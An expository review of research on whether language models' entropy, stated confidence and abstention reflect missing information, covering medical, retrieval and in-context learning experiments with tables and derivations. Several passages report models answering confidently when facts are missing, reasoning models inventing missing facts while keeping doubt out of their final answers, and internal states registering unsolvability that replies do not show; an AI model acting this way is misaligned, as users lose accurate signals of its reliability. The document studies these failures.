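On the 41 biased questions, neither confidence nor entropy indicates that an answer may be wrong. These questions are most of the reason that the most confident answers in van Buuren's plots are not the most accurate, but they reduce the reliability of entropy just as much.

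GPT-4o mini was released in July 2024 and is several generations old, so these effects may differ in size in current models. The argument about the two measures still applies, because it depends only on how they are calculated.

### Whether softmax is to blame

Van Buuren suggests that a step called softmax causes the false certainty. A language model first computes a score z for every possible next piece of text, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

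pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

He argues that softmax concentrates probability on the most likely response even when the input carries no information. But softmax can produce any distribution that gives every option some probability. Equal scores give equal probabilities, and if 70% of a population have brown eyes, 20% blue and 10% green, scores of ln 0.7, ln 0.2 and ln 0.1 reproduce those shares exactly. If a model gives brown 99%, the error is in its learned scores.

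Van Buuren chose a sampling temperature of 0.7, which concentrates the distribution. At this temperature, the eye colours would appear in shares of about 81%, 14% and 5%, and the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.59 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would remove this distortion without changing the model.

As a remedy, he proposes that models borrow from predictive mean matching and draw from an "implicit donor pool" in their learned knowledge. Such a model would name eye colours as often as they occur in the population, but a model with accurate probabilities already does this when it samples from its softmax output. Language models have no stored records to copy, so drawing from an implicit pool is hard to distinguish from drawing from a predictive distribution.

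Van Buuren did not test the proposal, but the survey results are relevant to it. TabPFN imputes by sampling from its predicted probabilities at a temperature of 1, and its coverage came close to that of predictive mean matching when answers were missing by chance. Giving gpt-oss-120b real donors, by including similar respondents in the prompt, also raised its coverage considerably. Both findings suggest that good imputation depends more on relevant data than on replacing softmax.

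### Exam questions with facts removed

*Prompting the Unknown* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with several models and more samples. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and removed increasingly large parts of the case descriptions. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and open models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. Each model answered every version of each question 100 times at a temperature of 1.

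The group removed text in three ways. They deleted random sentences, replaced random tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads) with spaces, or asked the language model to quote the key facts in a case, such as events and places, and then deleted those quotations. With each method, they added to the earlier removals, so each successive text contained less information than the one before.

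Accuracy fell steadily for every model under all three methods, and average entropy rose. In their main results, Zhang and colleagues report that entropy rose at every step only for the larger models. In an appendix, they say it did so for all models, but they list Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest, as an exception in their limitations. Entropy that rises overall but dips at some steps still supports the directional reading, though it gives a user less reason to trust a small difference in entropy.

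The experiment averages over 100 questions, as a fair test should. The questions are multiple choice, with four letters as the possible answers, so paraphrases can't be counted as different answers. But the models still see the options after the case is removed, and the researchers did not compare confidence with accuracy, so the results cannot show whether the models became uncertain enough.

Another experiment gives evidence against the proportional reading. Zhang and colleagues took ten questions from RACE, a reading test, and removed one sentence at a time. For some questions, accuracy and entropy depended strongly on which sentence was removed, and several models relied on the same sentences.

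Entropy also varies between models that have the same information. The researchers selected five RACE questions whose meaning six models described in the same way when asked. They then drew 500 answers per model with the full text included. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemma2-27B were always right, with zero entropy. Llama3-8B was right only 25% of the time on one question, with an entropy of 1.76 bits out of a possible 2. On another question, Qwen2-1.5B gave the same wrong answer all 500 times, so its entropy was also zero. This is the same kind of error as in the biased group in van Buuren's experiment, which appeared when text was missing, but Qwen2-1.5B had the full text.

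More information can make up for a weaker model. On the medical questions, Gemma2-27B given the full case did better than GPT-4o mini given 80% of it or less.

### A theorem about informative prompts

Zhang and colleagues propose the prompt-response concept model to explain such results. In this model, a language model first infers a "prompt concept", its understanding of the task and the relevant facts. It then chooses a "response concept", the content of the reply, and finally puts that content into words. For a request to schedule a meeting, the prompt concept would include the date, time and room, and the response concept would be an email with those details.

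This gives four sources of variation: missing facts in the prompt, errors by the model, randomness in the task itself, and different wordings of the same reply. If X is the prompt, Z_x the prompt concept, Z_y the response concept and Y the response, the paper derives the bound

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y | Z_y) + H(Z_y | Z_x) + H(Z_x | X).

The last term shrinks as the prompt specifies the task more fully. The paper's main theorem is the stronger claim that H(Y | X) itself "strictly decreases" as prompts become more informative.

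A more informative prompt does not always reduce uncertainty, because one surprising fact can leave a correct reasoner less certain, as a positive test for a rare disease can. The theorem holds only because H(Y | X) is an average over all the prompts that might occur. Zhang and colleagues do not always distinguish this average from the uncertainty for a single prompt. They also write that a more informative prompt reduces the uncertainty of the response, which a reader may take to apply to every prompt.

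The proof of strict decrease has a separate problem. It assumes that the entropy of the response equals the average entropy that would remain if the prompt concept were known. The correct equation has another term:

H(Y | X) = H(Y | Z_x) + I(Y; Z_x | X).

The blood test from the second section shows how much the term missing from the proof matters. Let Z_x be the test result and Y the diagnosis. The first term, the average entropy of Y once Z_x is known, is 0.359 bits whether or not the prompt includes the result. Without the result, the true entropy is 0.965 bits, and the missing term supplies the other 0.606. A better prompt therefore reduces the true entropy only by shrinking the missing term.

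The entropy identity repairs most of the argument. Adding text X′ to a prompt X lowers the average entropy of the answer Y by I(Y; X′ | X), which is zero if X′ adds no information about Y beyond what X already provides. Text that clarifies the task may therefore leave the entropy unchanged. For example, a room number makes a meeting request more specific but doesn't help answer "Is the meeting in the morning?"

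The theorem therefore guarantees no more than that identity does, and only for coherent probabilities. A language model's probabilities may not be coherent, so the MedQA results are evidence in their own right.

### Documents that add no information

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents and adds them to the prompt with the user's question. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested how seven uncertainty measures respond to such documents. They generated ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 with two older open models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, using a sample of 3,000 questions from each of three benchmarks.

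They included a control that van Buuren's experiment lacks, a document irrelevant to the question. The table shows the average semantic entropy on PopQA, one of the benchmarks. Semantic entropy is like response entropy but groups answers with the same meaning.

| Model | No document | Irrelevant document | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 |
| Mistral | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |

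An irrelevant document lowered Mistral's entropy by 80% as much as a relevant one did, although it did not improve accuracy. The irrelevant document would have resolved 34% of the uncertainty according to a resolution ratio calculated from these averages. The result would also pass the directional test, since entropy is higher without the document than with it. Some of the fall in van Buuren's experiment could likewise come from the presence of a paragraph rather than its content. A second condition with an unrelated paragraph of the same length would separate the two effects.

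Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to encourage a patient to do physiotherapy. Its replies varied more when they added irrelevant sentences to the prompt. The results aren't directly comparable, because PopQA questions need short factual answers and the physiotherapy prompt needs free text. But irrelevant text can evidently increase or decrease the spread of a model's answers, which makes the spread an unreliable measure of missing information.

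Soudani and colleagues also set out five axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it is given documents, assuming the documents are accurate and do not contradict each other. A search program chose the documents for the first four rows below, while the last row uses deliberately irrelevant ones. All figures are semantic entropies for Llama2-chat on PopQA.

| What happens when documents arrive | Uncertainty should | Average before and after | Questions that comply |
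|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, and the documents support it | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 | 72% |
| Same answer, but the documents contradict it | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 | 32% |
| A wrong answer becomes right | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 | 94% |
| A right answer becomes wrong | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 | 29% |
| Same answer, and the documents are irrelevant | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 | Not reported |

No measure satisfied all five axioms in every test. Uncertainty usually fell when the model received documents, whether or not they supported the answer. The last row shows an exception, in which entropy rose when Llama2-chat received irrelevant documents and kept its answer. Because entropy still fell on average over all questions, it must have fallen sharply when the model changed its answer. The model may have picked up a wrong answer from the irrelevant text and then repeated it.

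Even a perfectly calibrated model can violate the fourth axiom, so not every violation is a fault. Suppose such a model is 30% confident on every question without documents and 90% confident with them, and is right exactly that often. On the few questions where a right answer becomes wrong, its confidence still rises from 30% to 90%, which breaks the axiom. The model has no information that identifies which 10% of its answers with documents are wrong. The proofs of the third and fourth axioms assume that a wrong answer always has higher uncertainty than a right one, which is a stronger requirement than calibration.

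The second axiom is more reasonable if the model can detect the contradiction. But for the figures above, the researchers counted a document as contradicting the answer whenever the answer was wrong, without checking what the document contained. They also ran a version in which a separate program compared the document with the answer, and the second and fourth axioms failed there too. The strongest evidence against the measures is still that an irrelevant document lowered uncertainty without improving accuracy.

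Soudani and colleagues partly correct the problem by multiplying the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on whether the answer stayed the same and whether a fact-checking program finds support for it in the document. On PopQA, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.72. The correction works by adding a check on the document's content, which repeated sampling alone doesn't provide.

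### Evidence from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated van Buuren's experiment on a model released in 2026. The closest recent result comes from *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026), which describes a system that interviews patients before it suggests a diagnosis. In 150 test cases, the researchers compared how complete the symptom history was with the entropy of five sampled diagnoses. Entropy tended to be lower when the history was more complete, but the correlation was only −0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to −0.02.

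Completeness thus accounts for about 3% of the variation in entropy. The study compares different patients, and some illnesses may be easier both to describe and to diagnose.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a system that asks for missing details before it answers a health question. To measure how consistent the final responses were, the researchers sampled each configuration 500 times per case, compared with van Buuren's ten samples, but they covered only four selected cases. They caution that lower entropy in these tests means the responses were more consistent, not more accurate.

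## Stated confidence and abstention when facts are missing

Most people ask a chatbot each question once, so they learn that facts are missing only if the chatbot states low confidence or declines to answer (which researchers call abstention).

Abstention depends on more than uncertainty. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p gains p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only if

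p > k / (1 + k).

If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, the model should always guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A model that fails to abstain may therefore be overconfident, or it may be answering as if the penalty were small. The tests below give the model no information about the penalty.

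### Questions with the facts removed

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. In one example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. Twelve of the datasets contain questions like this, which could be answered with more information. The rest cover other problems, such as false premises, matters of opinion and future events. The researchers made some of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems. For the medical dataset MediQ, they deleted all the information about the patient.

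They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem, even if it then gave a partial answer. A small language model classified the replies and agreed with human judges 88% of the time. The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

Recall varied between datasets. When the needed facts were missing, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abstained on 91% of grade-school maths problems but only 53% of graduate-level science questions. On MediQ, recall was close to zero. The question format may explain part of the difference. A grade-school problem without its numbers leaves nothing to calculate, whereas a multiple-choice medical question still lists options, some more plausible than others. A student would also guess in an exam, but a doctor asking about a real patient needs to be told that details are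 missing.

Larger models did not abstain more reliably. Average recall was 0.66 for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 for the one with 70 billion and 0.68 for the one with 405 billion. A general instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to question unclear requests helped more than model size, raising recall with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

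Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such an instruction fixes the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But the instruction adds no information about any particular question, so the improvement suggests that models had already detected that some questions lacked necessary facts and answered them anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained to reason at length, whose internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable even when their replies do not.

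### When the context is not sufficient

A question can be answerable even if the documents supplied with it do not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

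Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then tested several 2024 models on three question-answering benchmarks. The leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

Joren and colleagues believe the main reason for this is that the models had learned many of the answers in training. Some questions also had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right. In other cases the documents supplied one step and the model knew the next. For example, a document listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to know which of them had played a certain role in a television series. The classifier also made some mistakes.

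If a model is right half the time without sufficient context, its confidence in those cases should average about 50%. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would discard all those correct answers.

When the context was insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They also abstained less often with documents than without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The share fell from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is appropriate, because many of the documents contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of context also makes models more confident, which would fit the finding that irrelevant documents can lower response entropy.

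They also tested whether a model's confidence already accounts for missing facts. They trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the language model's confidence, then added a label for whether the context was sufficient. At most settings, the label improved accuracy on the questions the system chose to answer, by up to 10%, but it added nothing for Gemma 27B on one benchmark. If the confidence had been the correct probability given everything in the prompt, the label could not have helped, because it came from the same question and documents. Where the label helped, therefore, the stated probabilities did not fully reflect what was missing.

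### Confidence as hints accumulate

The guessing games of Zhang and colleagues, in which a model receives one clue after another, allow a finer test than a comparison of sufficient and insufficient context. In one game the model must name a city, and many cities fit the first clues. In another, based on quiz questions, the answer is unique from the start but the clues become easier. The researchers compared several ways to measure confidence in a guess:

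- The model states a number from 0 to 100.
- The model answers 20 times, and the share of answers that match the guess is its confidence.
- The model says whether the guess is true or false, and the probability it gives to "true" is its confidence. This measure is called P(True).
- The model says whether the clues leave the guess as the only possible answer, and the probability it gives to "yes" is its confidence. This is P(Sufficient), which the researchers propose.

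The table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the stages of each game, for the larger model from each of two families.

| Measure of confidence | Llama 3.1 70B, cities | Llama 3.1 70B, quiz | Qwen2.5 72B, cities | Qwen2.5 72B, quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 66 | 39 | 67 | 43 |
| Share of 20 samples | 57 | 16 | 69 | 32 |
| P(True) | 80 | 37 | 58 | 32 |
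| P(Sufficient) | 5 | 12 | 28 | 33 |

In the city game, the models were right less than one time in five, but most measures gave them high confidence. P(Sufficient) did much better, partly because it uses a stricter question. If five cities fit the clues equally well, a guess has a 20% chance of being right, but the correct answer to "is this the only possible city?" is no. P(Sufficient) therefore tends to be low, which brings it close to accuracy in a game where most guesses are wrong. In the quiz, where Qwen was right about half the time, P(Sufficient) had no advantage over sampling.

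As a control, Zhang and colleagues used empty exchanges, which contain no clue, and these affected the two models differently. In the city game, Llama's average P(Sufficient) rose from 14% to 28% after a real clue and fell to 3% after an empty exchange. Zhang and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the measure follows the evidence, but a correct reasoner's confidence would not change, because an empty exchange makes no other city more likely. Qwen's P(Sufficient) fell from 65% to 53% after an empty exchange and to 52% after a real clue. Its P(True) rose from 52% to 67% after an empty exchange and to 81% after a real clue, so about half of the rise seems to come from the extra turn itself.

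Confidence also changed when Zhang and colleagues gave the models the same clues in a single summary message instead of a conversation. The summaries made little difference to accuracy, but in a game of twenty questions, the smaller Qwen model's P(Sufficient) fell from 63% to 13%. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, so newer models may react less strongly to such changes.

### Exam questions with a warning or without the right option

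In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The models had to choose an option and state their confidence. In one experiment, the researchers added notes of increasing strength, from a mention that some clinical details might be incomplete to a warning that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. In another, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

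The calibration gap in the table is average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative number means underconfidence.

| Model | Accuracy, no note | Gap, no note | Gap, strongest note | Abstained when the right option was gone | Confidence when the right option was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | −1.9 | −3.8 | 19.2% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | +12.5 | +9.1 | 38.2% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | +19.5 | +17.8 | 36.8% | 87% |
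| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | +15.8 | +14.5 | 15.6% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | +48.9 | +47.5 | 23.8% | 100% |

GPT-5 was slightly underconfident with every version of the note. With 500 questions, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.7 percentage points, so its stated confidence was close to calibrated. Mistral's stated confidence was near 100% for every answer, but only half of its answers were correct.

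Neither experiment varies how informative the case is. A note saying that details may be missing removes no facts, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.4 points, although the abstract describes it as falling. A model that is right just as often with the note as without it should stay equally confident, yet Tahermazandarani and colleagues fault the models for staying confident despite the notes. Overconfidence is a real problem in four of the models, but they were already overconfident before the researchers added any notes.

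Deleting the correct option removes nothing from the case description, so a knowledgeable doctor can still work out the answer and see that the list omits it. The abstention option is therefore false if read literally, and "none of the above" would have been fairer. The low abstention rates show that models tend to pick from a list even when every listed answer is wrong, but not what they would do if the patient's blood results were missing.

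The models still differed in how their confidence changed when the right option was removed. GPT-5 rarely abstained, but its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%. It gave a wrong answer with confidence above 80% on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Llama-3-8B and Mistral became more confident. The results for Llama-3-8B need some caution, because its reported shares of abstentions and wrong answers add up to only 95%.

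### Cases with clinical facts left out

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) did leave facts out of some cases. It used 45 invented patients with either probable Alzheimer-type dementia or cognitive problems caused by depression. The evidence favored one diagnosis strongly or moderately, or was evenly balanced. Each case was also clear, contained conflicting signs, or lacked something important, such as a cognitive test or an account from relatives. Each combination had three patients, and each patient was tested with three prompt wordings, for a total of nine trials per combination. The main model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI.

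In cases that had a right answer, the model's average confidence fell from 84% when the case was clear to 73% when facts were missing, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. The model therefore passed the directional test but was underconfident in both conditions. Its answer to every incomplete case also included a statement that it needed more information.

The study's most striking result comes from conflicting evidence rather than missing facts. When the signs moderately favoured Alzheimer-type dementia but some pointed to depression, the model was right in four of nine trials (44.4%), with an average confidence of 72.8%. These trials covered only three patients. Even if the nine trials were independent, a 95% interval for the accuracy would run from about 14% to 79%, which includes the stated confidence. This was also the worst result among the twelve combinations with a right answer,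 and the worst of many small samples will often look bad by chance. The result justifies testing more such patients, but it does not establish that the model is overconfident about them.

Nazzal also ran GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, on the same cases. It answered correctly in all 108 trials that had a right answer, but its average confidence was 79%, so it was underconfident by 21 points. Its confidence varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence. Because it made no errors, the cases were too easy to show whether it would be less confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

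Doctors start with incomplete information about a patient and have to decide what to ask. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tests models on this process in a format based on medical students' oral exams. The model received a short description of a patient and could ask about the history and request a physical examination. It then gave a provisional diagnosis, ordered laboratory tests and scans, and gave a final diagnosis. The researchers also measured accuracy when the model received the full file at once. Accuracy in the table is the share of cases in which the model's first-choice diagnosis exactly matched the correct one.

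| Model | Accuracy before tests | Confidence before tests | Accuracy after tests | Confidence after tests | Accuracy with the full file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
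| Grok 3 mini | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

All six models were less confident before the tests than after, as the directional reading requires. For five of them, confidence rose more than accuracy. The difference was largest for o4-mini, whose confidence rose 40 points while its accuracy rose 17. Grok 3 mini came closest to meeting the calibrated reading's condition on changes. Its confidence and accuracy both rose 6 points, though its confidence was 20 points too high both before and after the tests.

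Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Llama-4 Maverick requested only part of the available information and were right about half as often as when they had all of it. Their final confidence was still higher than even the full file would have justified, and a model that is 77% confident has little reason to order another test.

These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence, because diagnoses closely related to the correct one are counted as wrong. Chiu and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score, which subtracts the confidence placed in wrong diagnoses from the confidence placed in exact or approximate matches. This score was positive for every model, before and after the tests.

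### Why stated confidence and sampled answers disagree

A coherent reasoner's stated confidence in an answer would match how often it gives that answer when sampled. If it gave celiac disease a probability of 0.6, it would name that disease in 60% of samples at a temperature of 1 and say "60%" when asked. A language model produces its answer and its stated confidence through separate predictions. The sampled answers follow the model's probabilities for the possible answers. The model predicts the stated figure as further text, based on the question, the answer it has just given and what it has learned about how people express confidence.

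Tahermazandarani and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability more directly. For four of their models, they could read the probability of the chosen option, which is roughly the share of samples in which that option would appear. With the right option deleted, Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97% in its chosen options but gave them an average probability of 28%, close to the 25% for a random pick among four options. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% and gave its chosen options an average probability of 88%, although all the medical answers were wrong. The two measures can therefore agree without either being calibrated.

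Models that reason before they answer have another cause of disagreement. Write r for a chain of reasoning, x for the question and a for the answer. The probability of the answer is then

p(a | x) = Σ p(a | x, r) p(r | x),

where the sum runs over all the chains that the model might write. Repeated sampling draws a new chain each time, so the shares of the answers approximate the left-hand side. But a model that states its confidence after one chain has that chain in front of it, and its figure is closer to p(a | x, r).

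Suppose a model diagnoses the tired patient without the blood results. In six out of ten chains, it assumes that the antibody test would be negative and concludes that the cause is a poor diet. In the other four, it assumes a positive result and concludes celiac disease. Within each chain the conclusion looks 95% certain, so the model states 95% every time, while the sampling-based confidence in a poor diet is 60%. Like a single imputation, one chain cannot show how much the result depends on the assumed value.

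Stated confidence can also be a better measure than agreement between samples. On van Buuren's 41 biased questions, the samples all agreed and were all wrong, but a model could still state low confidence if it had learned that it often gets such questions wrong.

Neither stated confidence nor sampling-based confidence is reliably better. In Zhang and colleagues' quiz, sampling-based confidence was closer to accuracy than stated confidence for both large models. In the city game, both measures were off by more than 55 points. The high sampling-based confidence means the models kept naming the same wrong city, so drawing more samples would not have revealed the problem.

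### Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice that a fact is missing, but also more chances to assume one. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Both reasoning models were more accurate, but their abstention recall was lower by an average of 24 points. DeepSeek R1 Distill had an accuracy of 81% and a recall of 0.46, compared with 78% and 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B. The model s1.1 had an accuracy of 80% and a recall of 0.43, compared with 75% and 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B.

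The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and then used them to solve the problem. Doubt appeared more often in their chains of reasoning than in their final answers, so a user who read only the answer could miss it.

This comparison shows the effect of a kind of training, which may differ from the effect of longer reasoning. To test length separately, Kirichenko and colleagues capped s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, accuracy improved on answerable questions, but abstention did not improve on the grade-school problems and got worse on another set of maths problems.

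Changing the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. On science questions without their context, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two maths sets, the setting changed recall by no more than 3 points. OpenAI does not disclose how the setting works, so the cause is unclear. But o1's average recall was 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69, which suggests that a model can learn to reason at length without losing as much recall as s1.1 did.

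Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, studied stated confidence in four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025. The models' stated confidence was often above 85% when their answers were wrong. Their overconfidence increased with deeper reasoning, especially on the questions they got wrong. The larger increase on those questions could arise partly because deeper reasoning corrects the easier mistakes and leaves the most convincing ones.

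Mei and colleagues used standard benchmarks with the questions intact, so their results mainly concern models' doubt about their own knowledge and reasoning, and cannot show how confidence changes when a fact is removed. Together with the s1.1 experiment, though, these results give little reason to expect that more reasoning alone will make a model more cautious.

Mei and colleagues had a model review the earlier chain of reasoning and state a new confidence in the answer, without changing the answer. In the more critical versions, they told the model to look for flaws. The review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such a review might catch an invented blood result if the model checks each assumption against the question.

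## Whether predictions from examples in a prompt follow Bayes' rule

A user can teach a language model a task without changing its parameters by putting worked examples in the prompt, like the labelled film reviews that Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it gives them another way to vary how much information a model has. The experiments in the last two sections mostly removed facts about the case in question. Removing worked examples reduces the evidence about the rule that connects cases to answers, so it mainly concerns parameter uncertainty, not missing-input uncertainty.

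According to a popular hypothesis, in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. The model would start with a prior over possible rules θ, update it on the examples z₁, …, zₙ in the prompt, and average its predictions over the posterior, as a Bayesian neural network averages over its parameters.

Xie and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical basis in 2022. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that their result applies to an ideal predictor trained on a particular family of artificial sources, not to arbitrary prompts.

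If the hypothesis is right, uncertainty about the rule should shrink at a predictable rate as examples are added. For a coin whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the correct probability of heads on the next toss, after n tosses with h heads, is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If half the tosses are heads, the standard deviation of the posterior for θ is 0.14 after 10 tosses, 0.07 after 50 and 0.035 after 200, so quadrupling the number of tosses roughly halves it, and removing tosses widens it again at the same rate. The predicted probability of heads stays at 0.5 throughout, and the entropy of the next toss stays at 1 bit, as it would for a coin known to be fair. Measuring only that entropy would therefore miss the change in uncertainty about θ.

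### The martingale property

Experiments that remove information from a model's input show whether its answers become more spread out. With coin tosses, researchers know the correct probabilities and can also test whether the spread comes from coherent averaging.

Suppose a Bayesian reasoner has seen two heads and one tail. The probability of heads on the fourth toss is 3/5, or 0.6. To predict the fifth toss without seeing the fourth, the reasoner imagines both results. After a head, the probability of another would be 4/6, and after a tail it would be 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as for the fourth toss. This is the martingale property. In general, for every k,

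p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ).

Suppose a language model also gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the fourth toss, but gives heads on the fifth toss 0.8 after a simulated head and 0.5 after a simulated tail. Its overall probability of heads on the fifth toss is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. The prediction has risen from 0.6 to 0.68 without any new evidence, since the model generated the fourth toss itself.

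No prior over θ can produce this pair of predictions. A Bayesian who believes the tosses are independent and come from one coin gives a sequence with h heads and t tails the probability ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ p(θ) dθ. This probability depends on the numbers of heads and tails but not on their order, a property called exchangeability. Swapping the fourth and fifth tosses therefore leaves it unchanged, so both tosses must have the same probability of heads. De Finetti proved the converse, that any predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable acts as if it had a prior over some θ.

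A model that always answers 0.5 passes the test, so passing does not prove that a model learns well. Failing the test rules out Bayesian inference only for exchangeable data. Someone who thinks the coin may be swapped halfway through has good reason to consider the order of the tosses, and may fail the test while following Bayes' rule.

### The first results

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to language models. They give the example of a company halfway through a drug trial with 100 patients. The company uses a language model for multiple imputation. It has the model generate the missing patients, repeats this many times, and continues the trial if the drug does well enough on average. If the model's predictions drift as it adds generated patients, the company's decision can depend on the order in which they are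 generated.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of examples, let it continue the series many times, and calculated two statistics. The first measures whether the average value stays the same from the start of a continuation to the end. The second measures whether a generated value is as closely related to a distant later value as to the next one. A model that tends to copy the previous value can pass the first test but fails the second. The researchers compared both statistics with the 95% range from a Bayesian model put through the same procedure.

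| Task | Examples given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 outside it for two of three coins |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent deviations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | All models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly outside |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested, both outside |

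An unusual prior is unlikely to explain the failures. With 50 tosses the data outweigh most priors, and a reference model that initially expected mostly tails gave nearly the same range. But small errors add up in long continuations. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it would make at least one in 63% of continuations of 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues focused on short continuations for this reason, and the short coin-toss results are fairly favourable to the hypothesis.

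A third statistic, the spread in the share of heads across a model's continuations, measures how uncertain the model is about θ. A reasoner who is certain that a coin is fair and one who knows nothing about it can both give heads a probability of 0.5, but the first reasoner's continuations will contain about half heads, while the second's may contain almost any share. For a fair coin, this spread shrank more slowly with added examples in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than in the Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few examples. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

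Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results rule out exact Bayesian inference on these tasks, but they don't show how far off the predictions are. The tasks are also deliberately simple, and the models date from 2023 or earlier.

### How large the errors are

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the test but argue that the failures add little to the models' loss. They measure this effect as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's prediction and the correct Bayesian one, which equals the model's average extra loss. They also prove that the average extra loss from using one order of the examples is the sum of the extra loss that remains after averaging the predictions over many orders and the loss added by using a single order.

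The table shows the divergence, in bits, after averaging over orders. The models are from the open Qwen2.5 family, and the tasks are predicting coin flips and predicting the output of a source with four possible symbols.

| Examples in the prompt | Coin, 7B model | Coin, 14B model | Four symbols, 7B model | Four symbols, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.116 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
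| 64 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
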